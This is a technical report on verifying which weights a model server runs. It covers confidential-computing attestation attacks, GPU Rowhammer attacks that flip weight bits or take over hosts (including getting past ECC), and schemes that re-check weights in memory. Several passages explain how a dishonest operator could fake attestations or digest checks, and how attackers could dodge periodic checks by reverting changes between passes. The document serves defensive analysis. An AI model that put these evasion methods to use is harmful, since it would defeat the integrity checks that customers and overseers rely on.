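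The result contradicts a claim made a month earlier in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware detects replayed memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues explain that the processor can check that data is encrypted but not that it is the latest version. The attack has a more limited effect on AMD's equivalent technology, SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

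Both manufacturers replied that DDRop falls outside their threat models because it requires physical access. Intel had taken the same position on earlier attacks, stating that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. It therefore did not plan to list those attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD did not plan a fix for TEE.fail either, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. A fix is unlikely for processors already in use, since Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change how those processors encrypt memory.

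Other attacks need no physical access, and those published in 2026 mostly concern AMD:

- StackWarp let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had released processor updates in July and October 2025, before the researchers disclosed the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).
- Fabricked let a host that controlled the start-up firmware read and change protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time, and that AMD has listed firmware updates.
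- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how its researchers extracted, with software alone, the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.
- *Mior* (2026) achieved much the same as Fabricked by a different route. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, as Khandelwal, in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, points out.

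How much these attacks matter to a customer depends on whom the customer suspects. A fully updated TEE is still a serious obstacle to an intruder in another country who has stolen an administrator's password, because that intruder can't install a circuit board. Neither can a small hosting company that rents its machines from a large cloud provider and never enters the building. Software attacks remain a risk in both cases, particularly in the months between the discovery of a flaw and its fix.

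A company that owns its servers can open them at any time. It also has a commercial motive to swap in a smaller model, and DDRop's parts cost $159, far less than the GPUs it could save. If the company extracted a key as in TEE.fail, it could sign a report containing the root the customer expects while answering from the smaller model. A customer who suspects the company of this shouldn't treat its attestation as independent evidence.

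Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem to manufacturers designing server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, while many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Birkholz and colleagues had already noted in RFC 9334 that a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but distrust one that somebody else owns, because physical possession makes attacks possible.

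Some services now try to verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors whose location they know. Chuang and colleagues recommend both measures. The customer then has to trust whoever controls the building, which is an improvement if that isn't the company selling access to the model.

### Checking an attestation

A client that wants evidence about weights has to do more than confirm that the signature on the report is valid.

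| What to check | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the chip maker, which has not revoked the key | Anybody could have written the report |
| The report includes a random number the client has just supplied | The server could reuse an old report |
| The firmware includes fixes for published attacks, and debug mode is off | The operator could read or change protected memory |
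| The measured kernel and settings enforce the root and block other sources of weights | The server could ignore the root or load extra weights |
| The root matches one from a source independent of the operator | The operator could have approved its own substitute |
| The GPU is in confidential mode and belongs to the attested machine | The GPU report could come from another computer |
| The report is tied to the encrypted connection carrying the request | The request could go to a different server |
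| The processor is on a list of machines in known, secure locations | The operator could have attacked the hardware |

The check on the connection is currently the hardest to get right. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks, in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. A customer could therefore verify the correct root on the intended machine but receive answers from a different machine with other weights.

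Even without a relay, a valid attestation describes the server only at one point in time. In one Fabricked demonstration, the researchers switched on debug mode after attestation, and the virtual machine did not detect the change. A client that checked the debug setting in the report would have seen the correct value. Changing the weights in GPU memory later would likewise leave Modelwrap's root unchanged.

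A valid attestation, like a signature, doesn't show that the approved weights are free of backdoors. It also doesn't show which weights produced a particular answer. A customer has to infer that from the attested software, unless the server also supplies a proof of the computation.

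## How weights can change in GPU memory, and what error correction stops

Once a server has loaded the approved weights, an attacker without write access to GPU memory can still change them with an attack called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly, at least once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory on many NVIDIA workstation cards. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. A program that reads one row often enough between refreshes can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, even if that row holds another customer's data. The chips have a defence that refreshes the neighbours of rows that are read often, but researchers keep finding access patterns that bypass it.

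Researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card in 2025, after more than a decade of studying it in CPU memory. Rowhammer needs only software, unlike DDRop and the other attacks on TEEs that require opening the machine.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

A half-precision number uses 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F. For most values, the number equals (1 + F/1024) × 2^(E − 15), with the sign in front. A weight of 0.01 has E = 8 and F = 287, which gives about 1.28 × 2^−7. In binary, 8 is 01000. Flipping the highest of those five bits, which is worth 16, raises E to 24 and multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, to about 655.

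| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.01 | New value |
|---|---:|
| Sign | −0.01 |
| Exponent, highest bit | 655 |
| Exponent, second bit | 0.00002 |
| Exponent, third bit | 0.16 |
| Exponent, fourth bit | 0.04 |
| Exponent, lowest bit | 0.02 |
| Fraction, highest bit | 0.014 |
| Fraction, lowest bit | 0.00999 |

Most trained weights are well below 1 in size, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it has the same effect on nearly all of them. The damage is greater in bfloat16, another 16-bit format that many language models use. Because bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, the same flip would turn 0.01 into a number with 37 digits.

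One such weight can spoil a whole layer, because each unit in the layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. If a unit has 1,000 weights of about 0.01 and inputs of about 1, the sum can't go much above 10. If one of those weights changes to 655, it adds about 655 to the sum. The other 999 inputs then hardly affect the result, and the next layer receives a number far outside the range it received in training.

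Most flips do much less damage. Only one bit in 16 has this effect, and flipping a fraction bit changes the example weight by at most 39%. An attacker must therefore flip either many bits or one in the right place.

### GPUHammer and the accuracy of image classifiers

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000. This workstation card has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and cloud companies also rent it out. The attack targeted four of the card's memory banks, which are blocks of rows that operate independently, and caused eight flips, at least one in each of the four.

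The experiment assumed that the attacker and the victim take turns on the GPU's processor, as some cloud services allow. Their data can then be in the same memory bank. The attacker needed only ordinary user permissions, but ECC had to be off. The attacker also had to influence where in memory the victim's data was stored, because a vulnerable cell is useful only if it holds the right bit of a weight.

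The researchers tested the flips on five image classifiers with half-precision weights. A single flip in the highest exponent bit cut accuracy by between 56 and 80 percentage points. On the project's website, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) give the worst case as a fall from 80% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among a thousand categories.

This is direct evidence that someone without write access can change a model's weights in GPU memory. But an operator who ran even a few test images would notice the damage. The classifiers are also far smaller than a language model with 70 billion weights, so the result doesn't show how much harm one bit flip would do in a model that size. Other studies that Lin and colleagues cite found that a few chosen flips can plant hidden behaviour in a model.

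NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to switch on ECC, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

Three attacks published in 2026 used Rowhammer against the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of physical memory each program can use. A bit flip in the right entry can give the attacker's program access to memory that isn't its own, including the page tables. The attacker can then edit the tables to reach everything in GPU memory.

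GDDRHammer and GeForge both did this on the A6000 and the RTX 3060, a consumer card. They differ mainly in which level of the page tables they corrupt. An attacker can then use the GPU's memory to reach the host machine's memory. According to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*, GDDRHammer co-author Andrew Kwong described the result as full read and write access to the CPU's memory and "complete compromise of the machine".

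The IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of host memory a device such as a GPU can access, defends against that last step. GDDRHammer and GeForge work only when the IOMMU is off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the third attack, GPUBreach, gains administrator rights even when it is on.

These three attacks mainly give the attacker control of the machine, whereas GPUHammer changed weights directly. Control of the machine is worse for anyone relying on a model, because the attacker no longer needs to find a vulnerable cell that happens to hold the right bit. They can write any value to any weight, replace the whole model, or plant a backdoor with small edits. ECC wouldn't detect any of these writes.

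### How ECC handles one, two and three flips

When ECC is on, the GPU computes a few check bits for the data it writes to memory and stores both. When it reads the data back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. NVIDIA doesn't publish its method, but a textbook design shows how the comparison can locate an error.

Suppose each bit has a position number. The check bits store the XOR of the position numbers of all the bits that are 1. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. One more bit records whether the count of 1s is odd or even.

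- If bit 5 flips, the old and new check values differ by exactly 5, and the count changes between odd and even. The hardware flips bit 5 back.
- If bits 5 and 6 flip, their numbers (0101 and 0110) combine to 0011, or 3. But the count is still odd or even as before, which can't happen after a single flip. The hardware reports an error it can't correct, because bits 1 and 2, among other pairs, would have given the same result.
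- If bits 5, 6 and 12 flip, their numbers combine to 1111, or 15, and the count changes between odd and even. This looks exactly like a single flip of bit 15. The hardware "corrects" bit 15, which was fine, and leaves four wrong bits instead of three.

NVIDIA's ECC behaves similarly. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from experiments that each byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data, or eight half-precision weights. ECC can therefore correct any number of flips as long as no two fall in the same 16 bytes.

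After correcting a single flip, the GPU adds one to an error counter and the program continues. After two flips, the GPU stops every program running on it and needs a reset, but programs can go on using the bad data for about 10 milliseconds before they stop. During that time, the hardware's failed attempt at correction can make the data worse. Lin and colleagues counted between 2 and 13 wrong bits after such errors. They also observed a textbook triple flip, in which the hardware altered a fourth bit, counted the error as corrected and let the program continue.

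Two bit flips in the same 16 bytes of weights would usually cause an outage on a model server. The operator would have to reset the GPU and reload the weights, which removes the error. Three flips there could leave the server running with wrong weights until the next reload.

ECC check bits take up 6.25% of the memory on these cards, leaving about 45 GB of the A6000's 48 GB for data. Three A6000s could just hold the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B with ECC off, but the operator would need a fourth with ECC on. ECC can also slow inference by up to 10% on this card, according to Lin and colleagues. At that rate, an operator with 100 busy GPUs would need about 11 more to handle the same traffic. A hosting company might leave ECC off for these reasons if its customers don't ask about it.

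### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

GPUThor is the first Rowhammer attack to get past ECC on an NVIDIA GPU. It was developed by a University of Toronto team that includes the three researchers behind GPUHammer, and it opens the target rows up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. With ECC off, it caused between 72,768 and 377,552 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). The best-known attack on ordinary DDR4 memory caused about 550,000.

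GPUThor reports 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier GPU attacks, but those ratios compare its best result, on the A5000, with older results from the A6000. On the A6000, GPUThor produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte, about 150 times GDDRHammer's 758 and 7,000 times GPUHammer's 16. Press reports give a somewhat higher figure for GDDRHammer, which would lower the first ratio but keep it above 100. All the GPUThor figures come from four banks per card, which is about 1% of the A6000's memory.

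Many of these flips would do little to a model. More than half came from tests in which the target row held only 1s, so they turned 1s into 0s, whereas making a small weight enormous requires turning a 0 into a 1. The number of flips matters more, because with so many, two are likely to fall in the same 16 bytes.

If n flips fall at random among N pieces of memory, about n²/2N pairs of flips will share a piece. Four banks of the A6000 contain 33.6 million pieces of 16 bytes, and GPUThor flipped about 57,000 bits in them. Chance alone would therefore produce about 49 pairs. The researchers found 53 double flips, and the same calculation comes close for the other cards:

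| Card | Flips per GB, ECC off | Double flips expected by chance | Double flips found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 10 | 13 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 10 | 15 |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 266 | 306 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 49 | 53 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, which explains why ECC was good enough against the earlier attacks. At GDDRHammer's rate, an attacker could flip about 36,000 bits across all 48 GB of an A6000 and still have only about a one in five chance of a single pair. Lin and colleagues write that ECC stops all the attacks before GPUThor, while Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, reports that it can only slow GDDRHammer. The estimate helps explain this apparent disagreement, because it implies that ECC would stop GDDRHammer on most cards but couldn't be guaranteed to stop it on all of them.

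The researchers could test GPUThor with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that kept ECC off and didn't let customers turn it on, so those customers couldn't have followed NVIDIA's advice. On the A6000 with ECC enabled, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one silent error from a triple bit flip.

They turned these errors into two kinds of attack. The first crashes the GPU, which they could do about once an hour. If each recovery took 18 minutes, the machine would be down for about five and a half hours a day. The second uses up the GPU's spare memory rows. Each bank has eight, and the GPU retires a damaged row after each uncorrectable error. The A6000 ran out of spares in one bank within 18 hours and then reported that it needed replacement.

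The other attack gives administrator rights on the host to an ordinary program. It worked even with the IOMMU on when it used the silent error. When it used a detected double error, it worked only with the IOMMU off and had to finish within the 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped. In both cases, the attacker needed about four days to find suitable memory cells and then less than two minutes to take control. The whole process took 1.1 minutes on the same card with ECC off.

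The version of the attack that defeats both ECC and the IOMMU therefore depends on a single triple flip on a single card. This shows that the attack is possible, but not how often an attacker would find a usable triple flip. The researchers searched four of the A6000's 384 banks, so a patient attacker could search many more.

According to the paper, the A6000 was the only card on which the researchers demonstrated the takeover with ECC enabled, and they counted the 387 double flips with ECC disabled. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* made the result sound broader by reporting that the attack gained administrator rights on all four cards with ECC enabled, and that the 387 double flips also occurred with ECC enabled.

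NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the paper came out. OSG (2026), an organisation that pools computing capacity for research, summarised it for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now also recommends using the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and reviewing who shares each GPU. OSG warns that ECC shouldn't be treated as a complete solution and that a driver update can't fully fix a hardware problem. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where they were due to present the paper. Until then, anyone who wanted to use GPUThor would have to rebuild it from the description.

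### Which model servers are at risk

A Rowhammer attacker has to run code on the GPU that holds the weights; sending prompts to the model isn't enough. The serving company and intruders with administrator rights don't need Rowhammer, since they can write to the memory directly. An attack would likely come from another customer on a shared GPU, or from a malicious program that the operator runs without knowing what it does, such as a package that came with a downloaded model.

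This makes small models on shared cards the easiest targets. A 140 GB model fills several GPUs and leaves little room for other customers, so a company serving one can avoid the shared-GPU attack at no extra cost. It would still have to keep untrusted code off those machines, because a GPU with only one customer isn't safe if that customer's software is hostile. In the experiment with ECC on, the attacker was the GPU's only user and was trying to take over the host.

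All five attacks flipped bits in GDDR6, but the GPUs that serve the largest models mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on other cards, including newer ones with GDDR6, and found no flips. Only one of those cards, the A30, had HBM, and it was an older version, HBM2.

The A30 result isn't good evidence that HBM is immune. The researchers tested only 1 GB of its memory, using access patterns they had designed for GDDR6, and they acknowledge that other patterns might work. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after a row was opened about 20,000 times. In similar tests, ordinary DDR4 chips needed about 10,000 openings and older DDR3 chips needed 139,000, so HBM2 was well within the range of memory that attackers have exploited. But those tests used special equipment connected to the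 chips, and an attacker on a real GPU has to get past its caches and its built-in Rowhammer defence.

Newer data-centre GPUs have other protections. On the A100 and later models, an uncorrectable error stops only the affected program instead of the whole GPU. The latest HBM also corrects errors inside the chip. The paper claims that the A100's ECC has the same weakness against triple flips, so an attacker who could produce one might be able to exploit it. Nobody has shown that GPUThor can flip any bits on an A100. According to The Next Web, another outlet reported that the takeover could still work on the A100, which goes further than the paper's claim.

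A lasting fix probably requires new memory hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest error correction that can repair several bits at once, or chips that count how often a program opens each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Either would make Rowhammer attacks harder, though stronger error correction would use more memory and bandwidth than today's ECC.

### Accidental corruption

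Radiation or worn-out memory cells can flip bits by accident, and a slightly defective processor can occasionally get a calculation wrong. If the system keeps using the bad data and reports no error, engineers call this silent data corruption. The triple flips in GPUThor are a deliberate version of it.

ECC is much better at handling accidents, because independent accidental flips rarely occur close together. A 140 GB model occupies 8.75 billion 16-byte pieces. If one bit has already flipped somewhere in the model, the chance that the next random flip falls in the same piece is 1 in 8.75 billion, so ECC would almost always correct both. GPUThor defeats ECC by producing tens of thousands of flips in a small area, which ordinary radiation doesn't do. A failing memory chip can produce many errors in one place, but it would normally also cause a stream of ECC reports.

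With ECC off, an accidental flip in a weight stays until the server reloads the model. It probably won't matter, since most bits have little effect on a weight's value, but a flip in the exponent could be just as damaging as the one in GPUHammer. ECC cannot detect some accidental errors. If a faulty processor miscalculates a weight while quantising a model, the memory stores the wrong number with check bits that match it.

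An administrator can check the error logs for signs of an attack. A sudden rise in corrected errors on a card that has been healthy for months is suspicious, especially if it starts when a particular customer's program does. Lin and colleagues recommend watching for this but found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The log of retired rows lists only errors that ECC couldn't correct. A triple flip in a weight would appear as one more corrected error, so the administrator would have to compare the weights with a reference digest to find it.

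## Re-checking weights in memory while the model serves

Comparing a digest of the weights in GPU memory with a reference digest would reveal a bit flip that got past ECC or an edit made with administrator rights. The publisher's signed manifest can't supply the reference digest directly, because it lists digests of files, and the bytes in GPU memory often differ from those in the files.

### Why the publisher's digests don't match

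Serving software rearranges weights so the GPU can use them faster. It may split tensors among several GPUs, fuse small tensors into a larger one, store the numbers in a different order or quantise them while loading. As a result, the bytes in memory can fail to match any digest in the manifest even when the model is the approved one.

A tensor with two rows of four weights shows the problem. If the first row is 1 2 3 4 and the second is 5 6 7 8, the file typically stores them one row after the other. Serving software could arrange them in memory in any of these ways:

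| Arrangement | First GPU | Second GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, same order as the file | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Not used |
| Split by rows | 1 2 3 4 | 5 6 7 8 |
| Split by columns | 1 2 5 6 | 3 4 7 8 |
| Split by columns, then stored column by column | 1 5 2 6 | 3 7 4 8 |

The table contains seven different byte sequences, each with its own digest. After a split by rows, each GPU holds a contiguous piece of the file, so anyone could compute the reference digests by hashing the two halves of the file separately. After a split by columns, the first GPU's weights are spread across the file, so someone has to rearrange a trusted copy before hashing it.

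An operator can produce the references by loading the signed files on a trusted machine, with the same software and settings as the real server, and hashing the weights in memory. Each set of references is valid only for that software and those settings. A company that runs two releases of its serving software, at two precisions, on four GPUs in some places and eight in others, could need eight sets for one model. Anyone can reproduce the effects of splitting and reordering, which only move numbers around, but quantising rounds the weights, and a different software version might round a few differently and cause a false alarm. It is safer to quantise the model once, sign the result and load that.

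The checker also has to know where the weights are. Gan and Ghodsi explain in *Sentry* (2025) that PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, keeps each tensor in one continuous block of GPU memory but places the tensors wherever there is room. The checker therefore needs a list of addresses, and an attacker who can edit that list can direct the checker to a clean copy of the weights instead of the ones in use.

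Gan and Ghodsi implement a lattice hash, which could reduce the number of references. It computes a digest for each block of data and adds the digests together, so the order of the blocks doesn't matter. Suppose each block in the example holds two neighbouring weights, and its digest also covers the block's position in the original tensor. Whether the software splits the tensor by rows or by columns, the two GPUs together hold the blocks 1 2, 3 4, 5 6 and 7 8, so their totals add up to the same value and one reference is enough for both arrangements. This doesn't work if the software stores the weights column by column, which breaks up the blocks, or if it changes their precision. Added digests also have to be longer than ordinary ones to be equally hard to forge. Gan and Ghodsi used the method for speed and for shuffled training data, and tested it on single GPUs.

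### Hashing on the GPU

The simplest run-time check uses the CPU. *BridgeHammer* (2026), a paper about Rowhammer on computers whose CPU and GPU share memory, tests such a check as a defence. After the server has placed the weights in memory, and just before the model runs, the program computes their SHA-256 digest and cancels the request if the digest is wrong. The check took 206 milliseconds for 24.3 MiB of weights. At that rate, a 140 GB model would take about 19 minutes. The prototype ran the check only once, at deployment, so it would miss any later change to the weights.

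GPUs hash much faster because they can work on thousands of blocks at once. In Sentry, each GPU thread hashes an 8,192-byte block, and other threads combine the digests in pairs until they reach the root of a Merkle tree. One version first copies the scattered tensors into a continuous stretch of memory, which takes as much extra memory as the model itself, more than most servers have to spare. Another version reads the tensors in place and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model.

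This in-place version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The highest figure is for SHA3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions to speed up, the in-place version was up to about 30 times as fast on an A6000 and 52 times as fast on an A100.

Gan and Ghodsi state that a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash their largest model (8.6 GB). If that is the SHA3 time, the GPU took about 0.1 seconds, or 11 milliseconds per gigabyte. Four such GPUs, each hashing its own 35 GB of Llama 3 70B, would finish in about 0.4 seconds, so a full check every minute would use less than 1% of their time. This estimate is rough because Gan and Ghodsi didn't measure hashing on a GPU that was also answering requests. They designed Sentry to detect changes made before the weights reach GPU memory, but an operator could run the same hash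 again later.

Spoczynski and Melara explicitly aim to support repeated checks in the Intel Labs framework they published in October 2025. In their design, each GPU hashes its own portion of the model, and the GPUs combine the hashes into one Merkle tree over layers and portions. One of their example commands repeats the check every 30 seconds and sends an alert to a web address. When an operator installs a new version of a model, the framework hashes only the layers that changed and reuses the stored hashes for the others.

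Reusing digests saves time on approved updates but doesn't help detect tampering. If an attacker edits layer 40 and the checker reuses Monday's digest for that layer, the root will still match. The checker must read the memory again to find an unannounced change. Spoczynski and Melara acknowledge that a stored result can be out of date if someone modifies the weights after verification.

The paper claims that verification takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but its performance results section contains no measurements. According to its conclusion, checking a 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes. Even one second for 100 GB is 10 milliseconds per gigabyte, at least ten times slower than the first claim. That is about the speed estimated for Sentry.

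The paper's own hardware figures also make the faster claim doubtful. Hashing a gigabyte in a millisecond requires reading memory at 1,000 GB per second. The fastest GPUs in the paper can read at about 3,000 GB per second, so they could do it only if the hash computation kept up. The A6000 can't, because its limit is 768 GB per second. If the data has to come from CPU memory, the transfer alone takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte over the connection the paper describes.

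The paper's sample code does send data that way. It reads a model file from disk, passes the contents to the GPU for hashing, and then reads the file again to load the model. This leaves the check-to-use gap that the framework is supposed to close. The published listing includes only the main functions, so the full program may handle this differently.

The paper's table of capabilities lists GPU hashing as available now but leaves hardware attestation and "tamper-proof verification" to future systems with TDX Connect.

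### Checking a sample of the weights

A full check uses memory bandwidth that the model also needs, so some operators will want a check that uses less. *FATCAT* (2026), a paper about corrupting models in robots and other devices by disturbing their hardware, recommends regularly hashing the weights in memory and comparing the results with digests in secure storage. It notes that hashing all the weights each time the model runs would cause a noticeable delay, so it suggests hashing them at set intervals, when the device is idle, or only in the layers most important for safety, such as those that make a model refuse harmful requests.

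If a checker reads only certain layers, the others are an obvious place for an attacker to make changes. The checker can instead read a different random sample on each pass. The 140 GB model has about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, so a 1% sample contains about 342,000 blocks, or 1.4 GB. The checker needs a Merkle tree for the weights as they are arranged in memory and a trusted copy of its root.

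Suppose that an attacker has altered one block. Each pass has a 99% chance of missing it, and the chance that n passes all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% after about 298 passes. At one pass a minute, the operator would need about five hours for a 95% chance of finding the change. Larger changes are much easier to find:

| Altered blocks | Chance of detection in one pass | Passes for a 95% chance |
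|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 298 |
| 10 | 10% | 30 |
| 100 | 63% | 3 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 1 |

Random sampling therefore works well for detecting a replaced model but is slow to detect a single Rowhammer flip. The attack in *BadEngram* altered 32.8 million weights, which would fill at least 8,000 blocks even at one byte per weight. Checking a random 1% of the memory once would almost certainly detect the attack.

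A checker can also rotate through the memory, reading a different 1% on each pass until it has covered everything. It is certain to find a single altered block within 100 passes, if the block stays altered. But a rotation in address order can be slow to find large changes. If 8,000 altered blocks are adjacent, they may all be in the last 1% that the checker reads, whereas a random sample would find one of them right away. The operator can get both benefits by shuffling the list of blocks once per rotation and reading them in that order. The order has to be secret, or an attacker could predict when the checker will read each block.

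Neither method reliably detects a change that the attacker reverses between passes. Suppose a checker reads memory at the start of every minute. An attacker alters the weights five seconds later, lets the server answer requests for 50 seconds, and restores the original weights before the next pass. Every pass finds the approved bytes, even if the checker reads all 140 GB each time. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that attackers can avoid periodic checks this way.

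Random timing makes this riskier for the attacker, but the checks become less efficient. If one altered block is in place 10% of the time, a random 1% sample at a random moment has only a 0.1% chance of finding it. The operator would need about 3,000 passes for a 95% chance. The rotating check loses its guarantee, since the block may hold the correct bytes each time the check reaches it.

Reversing a change is easy for the serving company or for an intruder who can write to GPU memory. It is much harder with Rowhammer, because the attacker would have to flip the same bit back, and the memory cell may flip in only one direction. Periodic checks are therefore more useful against Rowhammer and hardware faults than against someone who controls the machine.

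### Checking weights as the processor reads them

Checking the weights every time the processor reads them covers even changes that are later reversed, because altered weights do harm only if the processor reads them. The check has to be very fast, since it runs during every computation.

Researchers have worked on re-checking weights in memory since at least 2021, first for image classifiers. Li and colleagues designed RADAR to detect flips in the highest bit of 8-bit weights, which do the most damage. RADAR adds up the weights in a group and keeps two bits of the sum. Flipping the highest bit of one weight changes the sum by 128, which always changes one of the two bits. Two flips in the same group could cancel out. RADAR makes this harder by using a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract, and by putting neighbouring weights in different groups.

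When an attack flipped ten bits in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, RADAR detected 9.6 of them on average. It then set every weight in the affected groups to zero. With groups of 512 weights, this raised accuracy from 0.18% to about 61%, compared with 70% before the attack. RADAR added less than 1% to the running time in simulation.

RADAR is a poor defence against subtler edits. Raising one weight by 1 changes the two bits stored for its group only about once in 128 times. An attacker who planted a backdoor through many small changes would alter some groups' bits by chance. With the secret key, however, they could try different edits until no group's bits changed.

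*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) describes a method for small devices that checks only the layers most vulnerable to bit flips. It stores hashes of those layers before deployment and compares new hashes with them while the model is running. Checking only these layers saves time, but it doesn't detect changes to the others.

A newer scheme, *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), applies this kind of check to language models and covers every block of weights. It stores the check values in the weights themselves, so the processor doesn't have to fetch a separate value for each small block. In a model with 4-bit weights, changing a weight's lowest bit moves it by only one step. SILK takes 512 weights at a time, which fill 256 bytes, and sets some of their lowest bits to encode a 36-bit check value. Many combinations of bits would encode the right value, so the software searches for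 one that does little damage to the model, then adjusts later weights to compensate.

Hiding a check in the data changes the data that the check is supposed to verify. SILK solves this by computing each block's check from the upper three bits of its own weights and the lowest bits of the previous block, so a block's own lowest bits affect the next block's check. Every check also depends on a secret key and on the blocks before it, so an attacker can't move blocks around or compute valid checks for new weights.

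A circuit between the memory and the processor checks each block as it arrives. The processor can use a block only after the next block has also passed its check. The circuit keeps results on the chip until the whole 8 KiB segment has passed a check against a longer, 128-bit value. These longer values add 0.2% to the size of the weights. After 64 failed checks, the circuit locks the key. According to the paper's analysis, an attacker has at most about a one in a billion chance of getting altered weights into the computation before the key is locked. The circuit also checks the intermediate results that the model stores in memory.

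The hidden checks have little effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.4% on average in each of the 4-bit models tested, which had up to 14 billion weights. But the bits must be chosen carefully. In TinyLlama, a small language model, perplexity rose by 29.5% with fixed bit positions and by 0.07% with SILK's method.

SILK added 0.41% to the time it takes to read the weights of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. A conventional scheme that stores a separate check for every 256-byte block, plus a longer one for each segment, added 1.95%, or 1.19% with 512-byte blocks. A simpler scheme with one check per segment added only 0.25%, but it lets the processor compute with weights before verifying them.

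An operator can't add SILK to an existing GPU, because it needs the new circuit. Qi and colleagues simulated the circuit and estimated its size and power, but they did not manufacture it. Including its buffers, it would take up 25% of the small AI processor in their tests. The tests covered 4 to 16 bytes per clock cycle, which is 2.4 to 9.6 GB per second at the clock speed used for the size and power estimates. An A6000 GPU can read data at 80 times the upper figure. A large GPU would need many of these circuits working in parallel, and the paper doesn't show how much space and power they would take.

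SILK also makes the problem of reference digests worse. Its hidden checks depend on a secret key, and the paper's security analysis assumes a different key for each device. The same model would then have different bytes on every chip, and no copy would match the publisher's signed files. Someone would therefore have to verify the original, embed the checks and vouch for the modified weights.

SILK discards results when a check fails, which stops the server from giving wrong answers but doesn't repair the model. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that also repairs the weights. It protects the upper bits of the most sensitive layers with an error-correcting code and stores the code's extra bits in layers that tolerate small changes. In one test, an attack on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights reduced its score on a general knowledge benchmark from 70%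 to 37%, and SANAI restored it to 70%. The code typically covers only 20 to 40% of the weights. The researchers also assume that no errors occur in the layers that hold the extra bits, so an attacker who knew this could attack those layers.

### Who runs the checker

A checker can't be trusted if the machine it runs on is compromised, because an intruder with administrator rights can replace it with a program that always reports success. A customer can make this harder by choosing which blocks of weights to check and sending a random number that the server has to hash along with them. The server then can't reuse an old answer, but it can still compute the right answer from an unmodified copy of the weights while serving a modified one.

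A dishonest company could serve the 35 GB four-bit version of Llama 3 70B from GPU memory and keep the genuine 140 GB on disk. When a customer asked for the digest of a random 1% of the weights, the server would read 1.4 GB from the disk, put it in the expected arrangement and hash it. A fast drive could supply the data in about a second. The answer would be correct even though the server wasn't running the genuine weights. A strict time limit might expose this, but an honest server under heavy load could also miss the deadline.

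Where the checker should run therefore depends on whom the customer or operator suspects:

| Location of the checker | Rowhammer by another customer | Intruder with administrator rights | Dishonest serving company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program on the server | Works unless the attacker takes over the machine | Intruder can fake the result | Company can fake the result |
| Attested program in a TEE that includes the GPU | Works | Works while the TEE is secure | Works unless the company breaks the TEE |
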